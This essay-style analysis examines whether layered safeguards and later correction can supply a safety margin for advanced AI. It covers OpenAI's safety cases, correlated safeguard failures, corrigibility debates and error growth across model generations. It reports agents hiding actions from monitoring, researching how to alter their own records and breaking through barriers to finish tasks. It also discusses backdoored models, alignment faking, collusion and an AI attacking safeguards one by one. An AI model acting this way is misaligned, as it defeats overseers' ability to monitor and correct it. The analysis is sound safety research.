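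OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and acknowledged that each new level of capability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommended practices include reviewing training data for flaws that reward cheating, keeping records that agents can't alter, and halting a model's training if it recognises tests too often. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

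These practices should lower the risk, and a limit on how often models recognise tests would make test results more informative. But following good practice does not show that the remaining risk is below a given threshold. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where things stood, but did not know whether it would be enough.

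By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. At each stage, staff judge whether the protections together are enough, given what the model can do and access. An internal advisory group may review their decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

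In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. A safety case that relied on that monitoring before the review would have contained an error its writers did not know about. The possibility of such errors limits how low any calculated risk can credibly be.

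In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. OpenAI therefore wants shared standards that limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the limits rising as confidence in safety techniques grows. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each set level of capability. This is close to stopping after the third generation in the example above, and it would prevent developers from automatically using each gain in safety to build more powerful systems. Anthropic has also slowed down. It delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

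OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable with little change in its score. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

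## Whether layered safeguards and later correction can supply the margin

A developer who can't show that a system is aligned well enough might still reduce the risk of catastrophe in other ways. She could surround the system with several imperfect safeguards, so that disaster happens only if all of them fail. She could also start with a roughly aligned system that lets people correct it later. Neither approach requires near-perfect alignment at the start, but the safeguards must fail for different reasons, and the corrections must come in time and improve the system.

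### What a shared cause does to layers

Engineers call the use of several redundant protections defence in depth. They often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, that rises to 10%, and a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be safer.

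Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there are three and each fails 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, the chance is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change this. To keep the risk below two in a million, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause.

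A developer can look for shared causes of failure by counting how often two safeguards fail in the same trial. If each fails in 1% of trials, two independent safeguards would fail together about once in 10,000 trials, and two that share a tenth of their failures would do so about 11 times. This method needs far fewer trials than waiting for all three safeguards to fail together, but it detects only causes that are present during the tests.

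Some causes of joint failure may stay dormant until later. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a future model will secretly work against its developers, and that each of three safeguards would then fail 90% of the time instead of 1%. From tests on today's honest models, developers would estimate the risk of all three failing at one in a million, but the real risk would be about 3.6%. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to 3.3%, while adding one that failed 30% of the time whatever the model was trying to do would reduce it to 1.1%. Dung and Mai recommend on similar grounds that researchers often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons.

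The Swiss cheese model also assumes that accidents pass through the holes by chance. An AI that is looking for a way out may be able to attack the safeguards one at a time. If each attempt on a safeguard had a 1% chance of success, the AI would need about 300 attempts to get past all three, compared with about a million if it had to beat them all at once. People can stop it if they notice the early attempts and respond, so layers protect best when every failed attempt raises an alarm.

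### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training or designing safe AI:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to get high ratings.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
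- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.
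- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. The table lists a case as unclear if they were unsure or if their discussion conflicts with their summary.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
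| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Narrow bad training causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
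| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. But Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with debate, so nobody can be sure that the two would work together.

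Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. A shared weakness in their table is a reason to suspect that two techniques would fail together. The table can't be used to work out how often that would happen, because Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is or how badly it would affect each technique. They also leave out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which might fail for different reasons. Monitoring could still fail for the same reason as other safeguards if they all relied on the same records. METR found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had researched ways to alter their own records.

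Some experimental evidence suggests that safeguards can fail from a common cause. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training on deliberately difficult cases could all fail to remove the backdoor, even when combined. Each method changes how the model responds to the examples it sees, and those examples may all lack the trigger.

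### Systems that accept correction

If the safeguards around a system aren't enough, people will need to correct the system itself. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that developers only need to get reasonably close to this, because a roughly corrigible AI will help them get the rest of the way.

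Christiano argues that most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences gets passed on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseers' preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseers would want its understanding to improve. Christiano calls the result a broad basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead towards the same good state. He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

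Christiano's argument requires an AI to predict a few things easily, namely that people object to being misled and that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. He thinks an AI can learn this without an accurate picture of everything people value, and that smarter systems will learn it more easily. His argument does not cover an AI that accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals. Such an AI would have a reason to resist if those goals differed even slightly from its overseers'.

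Christiano offers no experiments, and he accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin. An AI that learns corrigibility from training could also fail to behave corrigibly in unfamiliar situations, so developers would need separate protection against that. In 2017 he thought people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". That might justify optimism, but a developer who has to demonstrate a safety margin needs to know where the edge of the basin is.

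Supporters of corrigibility disagree about how to build a corrigible AI. Max Harms, in *0. CAST* (2024), proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because very few other useful goals give an AI no reason to protect itself from change. He doubts Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

Evidence on whether current models accept correction is mixed. A commenter under *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argues that language-model agents have plenty of problems but mostly don't resist correction, contrary to what the theory predicted. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers to finish their tasks, but people could still shut them down. But an agent that ignores limits when they get in its way is not very corrigible, and these agents had little chance of preventing a shutdown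 even if they had tried.

### Mistaken overseers

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that the overseers may be wrong about their own values. He treats the overseers and their corrigible AI as a single agent whose preferences are distorted. The overseers might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or use AI to have experiences that change them in ways they would once have rejected. A perfectly corrigible AI would help them do all of this.

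People and AI would therefore reach a good future only if there were also a broad basin around human values, so that people who started with mistaken values tended to correct them. Dai points out that such a basin would also help other approaches. If nearly correct values tend to improve, developers could teach an AI human values directly and would have less reason to prefer corrigibility.

One reader replied that the basin might be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A system that looked for mistakes in its own reasoning, as careful people do, might remove them faster than it introduced new ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be so careful, because he thought at most about three people were working full-time on how AI should handle such questions. Another reader argued that mistaken values are an existential problem only if they become permanent, which corrigibility is meant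 to prevent. Dai answered that overseers who don't want to change their minds could use a corrigible AI to make their values permanent. An AI that had learned their values might even be safer, because people could inspect what it had learned and notice the problem.

Dai's objection is strongest for someone who cares about the value of the whole long-run future. Overseers with poor values could still keep control of AI and live comfortably, so corrigibility might prevent a takeover without leading to a good future. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, beyond a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible AI would have to work out what people value, which makes corrigibility harder to separate from the problem of values. An AI can obey an off switch without knowing much about people, but to advise a government for decades without manipulating it, the AI would need to know which kinds of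 influence the government's citizens would accept.

### Learning preferences during use

Developers could also let an AI keep learning what people want while it works. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a way around their result on how much information a safe objective needs, since that result assumes the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about the world. The designer could instead give feedback during use on what she sees the AI do. The AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and pick up more information about her preferences from its surroundings.

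In the earlier example, the objective needed 4 billion bits because the designer had to prepare about a billion alternatives. If the AI first found out which outcomes were attainable and then asked her to choose among them, the factor of a billion would disappear, and the bound would fall to about 4 bits on the same assumptions.

Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert catastrophe. Feedback after an irreversible action comes too late. An AI could ask questions before acting, but only if it knows that it is unsure, and the AI in Cross and colleagues' proof is confidently wrong about the worst possible state. The designer must also be able to judge a plan that she couldn't have made herself. An AI that wants to keep its present objective also has a reason to avoid asking, or to phrase its questions so that the answers favor that objective. Learning during use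 therefore doesn't replace corrigibility, because it works only if the AI is already willing to change.

### Errors across generations

Christiano hopes that each generation of AI will help align the next. Suppose the error in each generation's alignment is a fixed multiple r of the error in the one before. After ten generations, the error falls to about 11% of its original size if r is 0.8, but grows about sixfold if r is 1.2.

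Each new system will probably also bring some errors of its own. If every generation adds an error of size n, and r is below 1, the total settles at

n / (1 − r).

With n = 0.05, the error settles at 0.25 when r is 0.8, but at 1 when r is 0.95. So even when r is below 1, developers who correct only a small part of the error they inherit can end up with a large permanent error.

In Christiano's picture, r depends on how large the error already is. A nearly corrigible system helps people reduce its errors, while a badly misaligned one hides them. A simple way to represent this, without any new errors, is

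r = 0.8 + 0.4e,

where e is the current error. Errors below 0.5 then shrink and errors above 0.5 grow.

| Error at the start | Error after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 1.02 |

The basin is wide, since a system can start with an error of almost 0.5 and still improve. But systems that start close together on opposite sides of its edge move steadily apart. This kind of correction lets systems recover from a much wider range of starting errors, but it doesn't make long-run outcomes vary gradually with the starting error. The developer still needs a margin, but must now measure it from the edge of the basin.

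The best evidence that r can be below 1 comes from weak-to-strong training. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the imperfect answers of weaker ones. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors, though not on every task. This is encouraging, but the experiments measured whether the models' answers were correct, and a model can answer correctly without sharing its supervisor's goals. Dung and Mai also knew of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the model giving it is much weaker than the one receiving it, so a large jump between generations could raise r.

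OpenAI's incidents suggest how r could exceed 1. If training rewarded an agent for getting past a block, as it could have in the hospital-data case, the behaviour might become more common in the next version.

### Errors that people don't see

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that repeated correction will remove the errors people can detect and then stop working. He imagines a company that can test its new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing leaks on the lake is easy, but it is harder to work out how the ocean differs, for example by estimating the largest waves and how fast the bolts will rust. Gillen thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to make similar estimates for them.

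Some of an AI's aims might appear only after it has run large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about what it wants. It might then stop deferring to people, much as a person can follow a childhood habit for years and drop it on realising that it serves no purpose. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that an AI's motivations must carry over safely on the first attempt that matters, which is harder to ensure if they are unlike human ones.

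Visible progress could be misleading. Suppose 90% of a system's error is visible and shrinks by 20% each generation, while the other 10% is hidden and grows by 20%.

| Generation | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Developers would see steady improvement throughout, even though the total starts rising after the sixth generation. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment in their repaired models, which gives some reason to think errors can go undetected in this way.

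Gillen considers two ways to find hidden errors. Developers could take an AI through each change slowly and test it as they go, but he expects a capable AI to recognise the tests. They could also read its written reasoning, which may contain no sign of an aim the AI hasn't yet discovered in itself. If they did find something worrying, they would probably train the AI until the sign disappeared, without knowing whether they had removed the cause.

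A reader asked why the AI could not notice such changes as they began and report them. Gillen agreed that it could when a change was gradual, but he thought most would be sudden, since an agent that examines a habit usually decides quickly whether to keep it. The reader answered that people often give up a religion slowly, in stages. Gillen agreed that this was a decent comparison and that overseers could sometimes catch the process partway.

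He concludes that corrigibility will almost certainly not survive the later changes. He bases this on imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging how plausible each one is, and he admits that someone looking for flaws may find too many. His argument gives good reason to doubt a clean test record, but it doesn't show how many hidden errors real training leaves.

### Automated alignment research

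AI systems might help find the hidden errors by doing much of the alignment research themselves. Gillen expects this to help only a little with current methods, because an AI doing the research would be guessing about future situations just as people do. To prevent problems before they appeared, it would have to invent a way of building AI that is easier to understand. He hopes that engineers or their AI agents will realise how poor they are at finding and fixing such problems, and push for a pause while they develop such a method. A commenter who had previously defended something like the basin idea now largely agrees with him, but thinks that an AI of roughly human ability, if it still behaves as though aligned, could give real help in predicting how its successors might go wrong.

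Automation would make research faster, but speed does not change r. Running ten generations in one year instead of ten years brings the benefits sooner if r is 0.8, but if r is 1.2, it leaves people a tenth of the time to notice that the error is growing. Automation lowers r only if the research is good, and people can confirm that only if they are able to judge the research. In Dung and Mai's analysis, human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate share this weakness. A misaligned AI researcher could also be a common cause of failure, since one flaw in it might end up in every safeguard it designs.

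### When correction makes outcomes graded

Suppose each generation does harm in proportion to its error. If r stays below 1, people can keep correcting the system and no new errors appear, the harm over all generations adds up to

(harm done by the first generation) / (1 − r).

At r = 0.8, the total harm is five times the first generation's. A system that starts with half the error does half the total harm, so the outcome varies by degree, and developers can weigh the resources better alignment requires against the harm it prevents.

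If r is 1.2, halving the error at the start only delays any given level of harm, by about four generations. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to bring r below 1. Pauses and limits on capability can help in the same way.

The sum also assumes that people will always be able to correct the system again. If the harm in any generation includes losing that ability, the later terms no longer apply, however low r was until then. This can happen with the first system able to resist correction, even if people fixed every earlier one. Correction can make outcomes graded up to that point, but that system must already be inside the basin when it gains the ability to resist.
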